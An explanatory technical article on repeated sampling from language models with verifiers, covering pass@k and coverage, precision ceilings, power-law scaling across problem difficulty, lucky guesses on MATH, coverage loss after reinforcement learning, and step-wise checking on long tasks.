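# Repeated sampling with verifiers: how much capability many attempts can add

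## The procedure: many attempts and one check

Repeated sampling is a way to get more correct answers from a language model without changing the model. A user gives the model the same problem many times, checks the answers, and submits one that passes. This can help because the model's output is partly random. The model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the answer is nearly the same every time. At higher temperatures, two runs on the same problem can differ in wording, method and result.

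The procedure itself is short:

1. Write one prompt that states the problem, and run the model on it N times, each run independent of the others.
2. Judge every answer with the same check.
3. Hand in one answer that passed. If several passed, take one of them at random, or the one with the highest score if the check gives scores. If none passed, there is nothing to hand in, and the problem counts as failed.

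In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) studied this plain version on programming and mathematics problems. They left out refinements such as showing the model its earlier attempts or the error messages from a failed test, though they expected both to help.

### Terms

An *attempt*, or *sample*, is one complete answer produced in the first step. When Brown and colleagues had a model fix bugs in real software, for example, one attempt was an entire back-and-forth between the model and a program it used to search and edit the code.

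The *single-attempt success rate*, p, is the probability that one attempt at a given problem is correct. It depends on the model and varies widely from problem to problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes three short programming exercises on which Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten attempts almost certainly include a correct program for the first exercise, but they include one only about 84% of the time for the second and about 5% of the time for the third.

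*Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. The programming literature calls it pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. To measure it, Chen and colleagues drew 200 attempts at each problem, counted the correct ones, and calculated the probability that k of the 200, chosen at random, would include at least one correct attempt. If c of n attempts are correct, that probability is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Averaging it over the problems gives pass@k.

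Computing 1 − (1 − p)^k from a model's average success rate can greatly overestimate the share of problems it solves in k attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten attempts. The success rates measured for each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

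A *verifier* judges an attempt after the model has made it. It can be a proof checker, a suite of tests, another model, or a person. Its *true positive rate*, τ, is the probability that it accepts a correct attempt, and its *false positive rate*, f, is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A *perfect verifier* accepts every correct attempt and no wrong one, so τ = 1 and f = 0. Some verifiers score an attempt instead of accepting or rejecting it. The most common of these is a *reward model*, which developers train to predict how good an answer is. Drawing N attempts and submitting the one with the highest score is called *best-of-N*.

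*Selection* means choosing one answer to submit, by any rule, and *verified success* is the share of problems for which that answer is correct.

### The two factors

Iyengar writes the chance of success as a product:

P(success) = P(a correct attempt exists) × P(it is chosen, given that it exists)

This holds by definition, because the procedure can submit a correct attempt only if one exists. It is useful because it separates two factors with different causes. The first depends on the model and the number of attempts, and it never falls as attempts are added. Over a set of problems, it is the coverage. The second depends mostly on the verifier, and it can fall as attempts are added, because each one gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong answer. Brown and colleagues make the same distinction between coverage and what they call precision.

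Suppose a model is asked to solve x³ − 5x² + 3x = 119, which has one real solution, and finds it on one attempt in five, so that p = 0.2. Ten attempts produce the answers 8, 6, 7, 5, 8, 9, 7, −7, 6 and 8. The user substitutes each number for x. Substituting 8 gives 512 − 320 + 24 = 216, which is wrong. Substituting 7 gives 343 − 245 + 21 = 119, which is right, so the user submits 7 without needing to know how to solve a cubic.

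The chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, about 11%, so the first factor is 89%. Checking by substitution is always correct if the arithmetic is right, so the second factor is 1. Verified success is therefore 89%, compared with 20% for a single attempt.

Without the check, a user who picks one of the ten answers at random is right 20% of the time, the same as with one attempt. The chance that at least one answer is correct is still 89%, but the chance of picking a correct answer when there is one drops to about 22%. The whole gain from ten attempts therefore depended on checking the answers by substitution. Submitting the most frequent answer would not have helped in this run, because that answer, 8, was wrong.

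A check that sometimes errs gives a result in between. Suppose the user does the sums carelessly and passes one wrong answer in ten (f = 0.1) while still passing every correct one. Out of a hundred attempts, about twenty are correct and eighty are wrong, and eight of the wrong ones pass. So 20 of the 28 accepted answers are correct, or 71%. More attempts would not change that proportion, so a user who picks at random among the accepted answers cannot do better than 71% on this problem. With ten attempts, the user already reaches 69%. This limit on verified success, which exists because some accepted answers are wrong, is called the *precision ceiling*. In Iyengar's notation it is τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

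Real systems show the same gap between the factors. Chen and colleagues drew 100 attempts per problem from an improved version of Codex, and for 77.5% of the problems at least one attempt was correct. When they instead submitted the attempt whose tokens had the highest average log probability, which requires no outside check, they solved 44.5%, so the second factor was about 57%. One attempt per problem solved 37.7%, so a hundred attempts added about seven percentage points with this crude selection and about forty with a reliable check.

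### Why a check can cost less than an answer

The procedure works best where checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives Sudoku as its first example. Solving a puzzle means trying many candidates against many constraints, while checking a full grid only requires looking for repeated digits in its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes.

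Factoring is a more extreme case. Cook points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that if someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and publishes only the product, recovering the primes is practically impossible, while checking a proposed pair takes a split second. In 1977 the inventors of the RSA cipher set a public challenge that came down to factoring a 129-digit number. In 1993 and 1994, more than 600 volunteers with about 1,600 machines took six months to find the factors, which a computer can multiply back together in an instant. But a fast check is not enough, because a model that guessed at the two 1,000-digit primes would have a p so close to zero that no feasible number of attempts would give it a noticeable chance of success.

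Proving that a large number is prime takes a lot of computation, but the finder can do extra work to produce a certificate that anyone can check quickly. Vaughan Pratt described one in 1975. To certify that n is prime, the finder supplies the prime factors of n − 1 and a number a. The checker confirms that a raised to the power n − 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by n, and that a raised to the power (n − 1)/q does not, for each prime factor q. For 229, the certificate gives a = 6 and 228 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 19, so the checker computes four powers.

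This check can accept a composite number if it doesn't verify that the claimed factors are prime. For example, someone can "certify" 85, which is 5 × 17, as prime by supplying a = 4 and claiming that 6 and 14 are the prime factors of 84. All the powers come out as required. To prevent this, the check should also require a certificate for each factor, down to primes that everybody knows.

Most computer scientists expect that some problems with quickly checkable answers can't be solved quickly, though this question, known as P versus NP, is still open. But for many tasks, checking an answer is no easier than producing one. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as doing the addition. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anybody can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people takes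 years. For tasks like these, a thousand attempts require a thousand laborious checks, and the user may be better off putting the effort into one good answer.

Preparation can shift a task from the expensive side to the cheap one. With an answer key, marking a competition problem is trivial. With a good set of test cases, nobody has to read a program line by line to find out whether it works. Someone still has to write the key or the tests, but only once, and the cost is then spread over as many attempts as the user cares to draw. (Wei goes further and proposes a "verifier's law", by which AI is easiest to train on the tasks that are easiest to verify.)

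### Early work

Programming was the first field to use this procedure, because programs come with tests. Kulal and colleagues used pass@k in 2019 for turning pseudocode into working code, and Chen and colleagues at OpenAI adopted it two years later. Chen's group wrote 164 small programming problems by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred attempts per problem. The group noted that pass@k is the result an oracle that already knew the tests would get by picking the best attempt. A programmer who wants a line of code completed usually has no such tests.

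School math problems have no tests to run, so Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), also at OpenAI, trained a verifier in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They drew 100 solutions to each training problem from a model, labelled each by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. On new problems they drew 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest estimate. This improved performance about as much as making the model thirty times larger would have, although performance began to fall once they drew more than 400 solutions. They justified the design partly by saying that verification is generally simpler than generation, which is plausible for word problems but, judging by Wei's examples, false for some other tasks. They acknowledged that a solution can reach the right number by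 bad reasoning, in which case the verifier is trained to treat it as correct.

DeepMind's AlphaCode applied the whole procedure to programming contests. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) generated a very large number of programs for each problem and discarded those that failed the few example tests in the problem statement. They grouped the rest by behaviour and submitted at most ten, which placed AlphaCode near the middle of the field in simulated contests. The system had no access to the hidden tests used for grading, so its own check was weaker, and Li and colleagues treat pass@k as an upper bound on what such a system can score. They also had to repair the grading, because in existing collections of contest problems, 30% or more of the programs that passed every test were wrong.

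### Single attempts and the systems built on a model

Brown and colleagues named their paper after the theorem that a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random forever will almost surely type the works of Shakespeare. Similarly, any model that gives every possible text some probability would reach 100% coverage with unlimited attempts, so the useful measure is coverage within a budget someone could pay for. Brown and colleagues gave three open models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem, or 250 for software repair, and compared them with a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models available. GPT-4o was ahead on all five sets of problems when each model had one attempt, but all three weaker models passed its single-attempt score when given many.

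That comparison is lopsided, since GPT-4o could have had many attempts too. On two of the five sets, both of mathematical word problems, Brown and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any attempt reached the known right answer. This measures coverage, not how often a user without the answer key would end up with the right answer. *Monkey Business*, Brown and colleagues' summary of the work, says "we're done" for the case with automatic checks and treats the case without them as an open research problem. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) makes the broader claim that the bottleneck has moved from generating a correct answer to recognising one.

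Most published scores still come from one attempt per problem, or from an average over single attempts. People use these scores to choose a model and to decide whether a model is too weak to be dangerous. The second use assumes that a model that fails on its own will also fail as part of a larger system. The results above give some reason to doubt that, at least for problems with a reliable check that is easy to run. How far a single-attempt score understates what such a system can do depends on how the success rate p varies across problems and how often the check is wrong, neither of which the score measures.

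## How coverage grows with the number of attempts

Research on this question starts from the measurements that Brown and colleagues published in 2024. They used five sets of problems, each with its own rule for what counts as solved:

| Set | Task | Problems | A problem counts as solved if |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics word problems | 128 | one attempt reaches the number in the answer key |
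| MATH | Harder mathematics problems | 128 | one attempt reaches the answer in the key |
| MiniF2F-MATH | MATH problems restated as theorems in Lean, a language for formal proofs | 130 | Lean's proof checker accepts one attempt |
| CodeContests | Programming contest problems | 140 | one program gives the required output on every test |
| SWE-bench Lite | Issues that users reported in real software projects | 300 | the project's tests pass after one attempt's changes |

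On the first four sets, the 10,000 attempts per problem came from two of Meta's Llama 3 models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A model with more of them is usually stronger and costs more to run.) Software repair needs longer inputs than Llama 3 accepts, so the attempts on SWE-bench Lite came from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open programming model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These were limited to 250 per problem to keep the cost down.

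The DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%, from a system that combined GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 128 problems from MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had at least one right answer to 82.9% after 100 attempts per problem and to 98.44%, all but two, after 10,000. However, the tested methods for picking an answer without the key got only about 41% right.

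Much weaker models gained too. Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, went from 0.02% on CodeContests with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000, a more than 300-fold increase that still amounts to only ten of the 140 problems. Pythia-160M, a tiny model from a family built for research, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. The one clear exception was the Pythia family on CodeContests, where all eight models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, still had zero coverage after 10,000 attempts at each problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

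Where coverage rose, it rose smoothly. When coverage is plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts, models from the same family have S-shaped curves with the same slope, and the weaker models' curves lie further to the right. A small model therefore needs more attempts than a large one from the same family to reach a given level of coverage, but both must multiply their attempts by about the same factor to get from that level to a higher one.

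### What the attempts cost

Several attempts from a cheap model can cost less than one attempt from an expensive one. Brown and colleagues compared three models on SWE-bench Lite at 2024 prices, all inside the same software framework for searching and editing code:

| Model | Cost per attempt | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | $0.0072 | 5 | 29.62% | $10.80 |
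| GPT-4o | $0.13 | 1 | 24.00% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.17 | 1 | 26.70% | $51 |

The DeepSeek model solved more issues in five attempts than either of the other models did in one, at less than a third of the cost. The table covers only the fees for running the models, not the cost of running the tests or of writing them where a project has none.

Each additional solved issue costs more as the number of attempts grows. At the same price per attempt, 250 attempts at each of the 300 issues would cost $540. The first five attempts at each issue solve about 89 issues, at 12 cents per solved issue. The next 245 solve about 79 more, at almost $7 each, which is more than fifty times as much but still cheap compared with an hour of a programmer's time.

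Prices depend on what a company decides to charge, so Brown and colleagues also counted the arithmetic operations that each model needs. For the same number of operations, Llama-3-8B-Instruct always had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter model on the three mathematics sets, but the larger model almost always did better on CodeContests. By Iyengar's count, one attempt from Llama-3-70B takes as much computation as 7.8 attempts from Llama-3-8B on MATH and 10.7 on CodeContests. Using the larger model makes sense only where one of its attempts achieves more than that many attempts from the smaller one.

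### From one problem to a set of problems

If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. This chance falls exponentially with k. With p = 0.01, for example, it halves every 69 attempts and is about 0.1% after 690.

Sets of problems behave differently. Brown and colleagues found that a formula with two fitted constants describes most of their curves. With signs chosen so that a and b are positive, it is

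coverage ≈ exp(−a·k^(−b))

When coverage is high, this is nearly the same as 1 − a·k^(−b), so the share of unsolved problems falls as a power of k, which is much slower than exponentially. (The fit is good for most models and sets but poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Lean proofs.)

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines how an exponential on every problem can add up to a power law over all of them. It reanalyzes the Pythia models' attempts at the 128 MATH problems, one problem at a time. The failure probability on each problem fell exponentially, as expected. Only the average over problems followed a power law, so the power law must come from how p varies from problem to problem.

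Let g(p) be the density of problems at each success rate, so that g is high wherever many problems have a success rate close to p. The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is the average failure probability:

unsolved(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k g(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1

After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the problems whose p is far above 1/k and almost certainly not solved those whose p is far below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. If the density of p near zero has the form C·p^(b − 1), for some positive constants C and b, that share is (C/b)·k^(−b), so the unsolved share falls roughly as a power of k.

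Iyengar gives a short exact version. Substitute p = x/k. For large k, (1 − x/k)^k approaches e^(−x), and the integral turns into C·k^(−b) times the integral of x^(b − 1)·e^(−x) from zero to infinity. Mathematicians call that last integral the gamma function, Γ(b), so

unsolved(k) ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

For b between 0 and 1, the rough argument overshoots this by at most 13%.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove the result in both directions. If the density of p near zero behaves like C·p^(b − 1), then −log(coverage) approaches C·Γ(b)·k^(−b) as k grows. Conversely, if −log(coverage) follows a power law with exponent b, then under mild conditions the density near zero must have this shape. Easy problems don't affect the exponent, because the model solves them early and they leave the unsolved share.

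The exponent b describes how concentrated the problems are near p = 0, where the model almost never solves them. If b = 1, the density is flat near zero, so there are about as many problems with p between 0 and 0.001 as between 0.001 and 0.002. Ten times as many attempts then leave a tenth as many problems unsolved. If b = 0.5, the density rises as p approaches zero, and ten times as many attempts leave 32% as many unsolved. In general, as *When More Sampling Hurts* points out, halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts. This factor is 2 for b = 1, 4 for b = 0.5 and 16 for b = 0.25.

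The same reasoning suggests why curves within a model family run parallel. If a larger model has m times the smaller model's success rate on every hard problem, then k attempts from the larger model achieve about the same coverage as m·k attempts from the smaller one. With attempts plotted on a logarithmic scale, this shifts the larger model's curve to the left. The measured curves are consistent with this explanation, though less uniform differences in success rates could produce similar coverage.

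The theorem doesn't explain why a set of problems would have this kind of density. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that people who build benchmarks deliberately include a range of difficulties, and that researchers are more likely to notice and publish a neat power law than a messy curve. If either conjecture is right, a user shouldn't expect the exponent from a published benchmark to hold for their own problems, which nobody selected to be evenly spread in difficulty.

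They also use the theorem to forecast coverage, by estimating the distribution of p from a limited number of attempts and calculating coverage at larger budgets from it. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this took between 100 and 10,000 times less sampling than fitting the coverage curve directly. Iyengar's test on real attempts is less favourable to this approach. A plain power law fitted to 32 attempts per problem on MATH and CodeContests predicted coverage at up to 8,192 attempts with an average error of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 3.3 points for a fitted distribution of p of a somewhat different form.

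### A worked example

Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability 0.3 on half of the problems in a set, 0.01 on 30% of them, and 0.0001 on the remaining 20%. The table shows the coverage, the percentage points each group contributes to it, and what the coverage would be if every problem had the average success rate of 15.3%.

| Attempts | From p = 0.3 | From p = 0.01 | From p = 0.0001 | Coverage | If all problems were equally hard |
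|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 15% | 15% |
| 10 | 48.6 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 51% | 81% |
| 100 | 50.0 | 19.0 | 0.2 | 69% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 1.9 | 82% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 12.6 | 93% | almost 100% |

The model solves nearly all of the easy half within ten attempts. The middle group takes about 1,000, and some of the hard group is still unsolved after 10,000. Because the model finishes the groups at different stages, total coverage keeps rising, by 36, 18, 13 and then 11 points for each tenfold increase in attempts, even though coverage of each group on its own follows a fast exponential. A real problem set has many more than three levels of difficulty, which smooths out these steps.

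The last column shows why the average success rate predicts coverage poorly. It averages problems that the model solves in a few attempts with problems that it hardly ever solves, and extra attempts on the easy ones add little. The chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)^k, is a convex function of p, so its average over unequal problems is always at least as large as its value at the average p. *When More Sampling Hurts* concludes that the curve for equally hard problems is an upper bound on coverage, and that the gap widens if the difficulties become more unequal while the average stays the same.

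Iyengar's example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH is a real case of this, with 61% coverage at ten attempts instead of 96%. The model almost never solves a third of the problems in a single attempt. Ten attempts solve few of these, but thousands of attempts solve most of them. The unsolved share of all problems falls from 39% at ten attempts to 17% at 100 and 1.6% at 10,000. The first tenfold increase cuts it by a factor of 2.3 and the next two by about 3.3 each, which corresponds to b rising from roughly 0.36 to 0.52. The curve therefore isn't an exact power law over this range, and coverage at large budgets is somewhat higher than the early attempts would suggest.

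### Lucky guesses

Many of those late successes are on problems the model gets right once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. MATH scoring is based only on the final answer, so a model can be right by luck when few answers are plausible.

*Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) compares the model attempts that Brown and colleagues released for the 128 MATH problems with a guessing strategy that ignores the question. The strategy submits the k most frequent answers from MATH's training problems, the same k for every problem. With a thousand answers, this list contains the right one for 73% of the problems. Every Pythia model did worse than the list.

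Stronger models did better than the list, but much of their gain came early. With 1,000 attempts, Llama-3-70B-Instruct covered 97% of the problems. Ten of its attempts followed by 990 answers from the list covered 91%, so the model's other 990 attempts added only six points more than guesses that took no computation. Yona and colleagues conclude that a model tends either to produce the right answer within a few attempts or to do little better than an informed guess. They found an even stronger effect on factual questions about people, places and other entities, where a list of common answers to the same type of question beat the models when the number of attempts was large.

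They also read the reasoning behind ten correct answers from Pythia-12B, the best of the models that lost to the list, and found it wrong in nine. In one case, the question was how far a cyclist had ridden when he met a friend coming the other way. The model derived 10 = 4x, concluded that x = 5, and gave the correct answer of 5 miles.

Before this objection appeared, Brown and colleagues had checked by hand whether answers that matched the key came from sound reasoning. They graded 105 such solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to GSM8K problems and found sound reasoning in 96. On problems that the model solved in at most 10% of its attempts, 11 of the 15 solutions they read were sound, and three of the other four were for a problem whose answer key was wrong.

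The two checks don't contradict each other. A fairly capable model mostly reasons its way to the answer on school word problems, while a weak model on harder problems mostly doesn't. GSM8K is also a poor place to look for lucky successes at large budgets. Yona and colleagues left it out of their tests because about ten attempts already give high coverage. Neither group read a stronger model's rare successes on MATH, which would best settle the matter.

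For now, Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH is poor evidence of hidden mathematical ability. The zero on CodeContests supports this, since no short list of likely answers contains a working program. The objection also applies to the evidence for the power law, because Schaeffer and colleagues took their mathematics data from Pythia models on MATH. The exponents they measured may largely describe how quickly a weak model hits on common answers. Their theorem is unaffected because it does not depend on why an attempt succeeds.

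How much the objection matters to a user depends on how the answer can be checked. Someone who can check a number by substituting it into an equation doesn't care whether the model derived it or guessed it. The same holds for Lean proofs and, to the extent that the tests are good, for programs. So the objection weakens the results on GSM8K and MATH, which depend on an answer key, much more than the results on software repair, contest programs and formal proofs.

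### Problems that no number of attempts solves

Even unlimited attempts can't solve a problem if an experiment's settings make p exactly zero, so the argument about typing monkeys fails in those cases. Brown and colleagues limited each Lean proof to 200 tokens and each program to 1,024. If the shortest proof that the model could write for a theorem takes 300 tokens, all 10,000 attempts will fail, and more attempts wouldn't help. On CodeContests they also used a common setting called top-p, at 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step, those that together hold the last 5% of the probability. A solution that depends on one of these tokens can't appear.

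Some problems stay unsolved because the benchmark's answer is wrong. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved every GSM8K problem but one within 10,000 attempts. In that problem, a man loses $5 on a horse race, wins $11 on the next, and then loses one and a half times his winnings, or $16.50. His average loss is $3.50 per race, but the answer key gives $3 because it multiplies 1.5 by 10 instead of 11. The larger model never answered $3, while the smaller one did at least three times, so the problem counts toward the smaller model's coverage because of wrong answers.

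For harder tasks, it is difficult to tell whether a problem is impossible or success is just very unlikely. Iyengar looked at 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues that people had screened for quality. Twenty-six of the issues were solved by none of the systems, and 67 were solved by fewer than 5% of them. A better system might solve some of these issues on its first attempt, and others may have tests that reject correct repairs.

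A run of failures is weak evidence about p unless the run is long. A problem with p = 0.0001 produces no success in 1,000 attempts about 90% of the time, and none in 10,000 about 37% of the time. In the worked example, setting the hardest group's success rate to zero would lower coverage at 1,000 attempts only from 82% to 80%, but at 10,000 attempts the difference would be 13 points. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) faces this difficulty in measuring how much ability a model loses after engineers remove some of its parameters. It draws 2,048 attempts per problem on sets that include all 30 problems from the 2026 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and warns that successes missing from such a sample may be rare rather than impossible.

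The distinction matters most for forecasts. A power law predicts that coverage will eventually reach 100%, but if some problems have p = 0, coverage levels off below that. *When More Sampling Hurts* attributes this ceiling to the model's capability, and no sampling budget can raise it. Iyengar saw signs of a ceiling by treating each of the 175 systems as one attempt and predicting the whole pool's coverage from a few of them. The power law overestimated coverage in every configuration, by 0.5 to 3.6 points at the largest budgets. A model of difficulty that allowed some problems to have p = 0 had errors between −2.3 and +0.1 points at those budgets, although its individual forecasts varied more.

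### Models of 2025 and 2026

Brown and colleagues sampled only models released in 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Developers also now commonly train models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems that a program can check and the training adjusts its parameters to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This raises the success rate of a single attempt, but it does not always raise coverage over many attempts, and sometimes lowers it.

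*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares versions of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, before and after reinforcement learning, with 1,024 attempts per question. In one comparison, the average single-attempt success rate rose from 19.7% to 31.6%, but only 12 of the 377 questions had a correct attempt after training and none before. Most of the improvement therefore came from questions that the untrained model already solved some of the time. On a contest problem about switching on lamps with as few operations as possible, the untrained model failed all 1,024 times and a trained model succeeded 74 times. Training also lowered the success rate on some questions, including one that the untrained model had answered correctly in 375 of its 1,024 attempts.

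*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) cites four studies from 2025 that found this kind of loss, called "coverage shrinkage", in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Training raises their success rate with one attempt but often lowers their coverage with many attempts. The usual explanation is that training makes the attempts more alike, so the model less often tries the unusual approach that a hard problem needs. In terms of the derivation above, training raises p on problems where it was already moderate and pushes it towards zero on some others. The coverage curves before and after training can then cross, unlike the parallel curves that Brown and colleagues found within a model family.

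This makes a single-attempt score an even less reliable guide to how a model will do with many attempts. Between two versions of the same model, the one with the higher score may be the worse choice for somebody who can afford 256 attempts and has a good check. For that reason *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports coverage at 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 attempts and treats higher single-attempt success with lower coverage at 256 as a failure of the training method. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

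Extra attempts still help newer models, though the gains vary widely between models. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered 51.81% of the easy and medium geometry problems when it always picked the most likely token, and covered 89.90% with 16 random attempts. On a harder set, coverage rose from 60.32% with 8 attempts to 68.93% with 16, which removed 22% of the unsolved problems. If that rate continued, halving the unsolved share would take about seven times as many attempts. These figures are based on final answers, so they may include some lucky guesses.

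*ScaleDiag* (2026) covers a different task, finding the point on a screen where a user should click. Eight attempts with a perfect check added 5.1 to 11.0 points for the four models tested, compared with one attempt that always took the most likely token. The room for improvement varied widely by model. Qwen3.5-4B gave both right and wrong answers across its eight attempts on 32.6% of the items, compared with only 9.2% for MAI-UI-8B. Where the right point came up often among the attempts, the most likely answer was usually already right, so more attempts added little.

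None of these measurements repeats the software-repair experiment with a current system. Iyengar searched for public data on repeated runs of one agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps) and found no release with more than about 25 scored runs per SWE-bench issue. That is a tenth of the 250 attempts behind the 56% result from 2024. Collecting 64 runs for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified would take 32,000 runs.

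## What limits the search when the check is perfect

With a perfect verifier, verified success equals coverage. The user never submits a wrong answer, so the search fails only if none of the attempts within the budget is correct.

### The 1/p rule

A problem with single-attempt success rate p takes an average of E = 1/p attempts to solve. The user always makes a first attempt, and if it fails, which happens with probability 1 − p, the user needs E more attempts on average. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. A problem with p = 0.2 takes five attempts on average, and one with p = 0.001 takes a thousand.

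Many searches take longer than the average of 1/p attempts. When p is small, a user who stops after 1/p attempts will have found a correct answer only about 63% of the time. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts, and reaching 99.9% takes about 7/p.

### What choosing among N attempts can add

A simple limit applies to every selection rule. Let A be any set of outputs, such as correct proofs, and let q be the probability that one attempt falls in A.

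1. The output handed in is one of the N attempts, so it can be in A only if at least one attempt is in A.
2. The probability that at least one attempt is in A is at most the sum of the N separate probabilities, which is N·q.

Choosing among N attempts can raise the probability of any kind of output by at most a factor of N. This limit holds even if the attempts are not independent, and whether a perfect verifier, a reward model or a person makes the choice.

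If each doubling of a probability counts as one bit, a thousand attempts supply at most about 10 bits of selection and a million supply at most about 20. Each further bit requires doubling the total number of attempts.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a related limit on how far best-of-N can shift the whole distribution of outputs. It measures the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the factor by which selection changes an output's probability, averaged over the selected outputs. The divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N in natural logarithms, or about 8.5 bits for a thousand attempts and 18.5 bits for a million.

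The limit does not apply to a stronger model, because its attempts come from a different distribution. If a weaker model solves a problem once in a million attempts and the stronger model solves it half the time, a single attempt by the stronger model supplies about 19 bits.

Measured differences are often much smaller. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen mathematics model, always picking the most likely token, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. With random sampling, the model without reinforcement learning solved 23.5% of them in one attempt and all 29 within 64. Choosing one attempt out of 64, which is six bits of selection, therefore made up for the training on these problems.

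Extra attempts don't always let an untrained model catch up with its trained version. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), three trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters stayed well ahead of their untrained versions when both had 16 attempts per question, while the gap narrowed for a model with 1.5 billion. Sixteen attempts provide at most four bits of selection, so the untrained versions might still have caught up with a larger budget.

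Open mathematical problems allow a similar comparison, with a nearly perfect check. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave language models 492 open conjectures about integer sequences and accepted only proofs or disproofs that passed a strict Lean check. The share resolved rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau up to $200 per conjecture. On a subset of 100 conjectures, the two newest models led the previous generation by only a few points. At that rate, a four-point lead equals the gain from spending about 2.5 times as much. The extra spending went to longer runs in which the model worked with Lean's error messages, so these figures don't measure the effect of independent attempts.

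### Long tasks

A success rate can be tiny because the task has many steps that must all go right. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A whole attempt succeeds with probability 0.5^20, or once in 1,048,576 tries. At 20 steps per try, one success takes about 21 million steps on average.

If a perfect check follows every step, the model repeats only the steps it gets wrong. Each step then takes two tries on average, and the whole task takes about 40. The task needs 20 bits of selection either way, but without intermediate checks the user has to find all 20 at once instead of one step at a time.

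*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result for any length D. The task is to produce a string of D zeros from a source that emits 0 or 1 with equal probability. On average, generating whole strings until one is right takes D·2^D symbols, while checking after every symbol takes 2D symbols.

Less frequent checks fall in between. If each of s steps succeeds with probability p and a check follows every m steps, the task takes s·p^(−m) step-attempts on average. For the 20-step task:

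| Steps between checks | Average tries per stretch | Step-attempts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 40 |
| 2 | 4 | 80 |
| 5 | 32 | 640 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20,480 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20,971,520 |

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves has a chance of about 10^(−456) of completing them all without an error, so sampling whole solutions is hopeless.

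They asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for one move at a time. They repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted. Every move was correct.

Voting worked in place of a verifier here because the right move was by far the most common answer. If one vote in a thousand is wrong and errors are independent, a wrong move gets three votes ahead about once in a billion steps, which leaves about one chance in a thousand of any error in the whole task. The errors weren't fully independent. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding malformed answers reduced the correlation.

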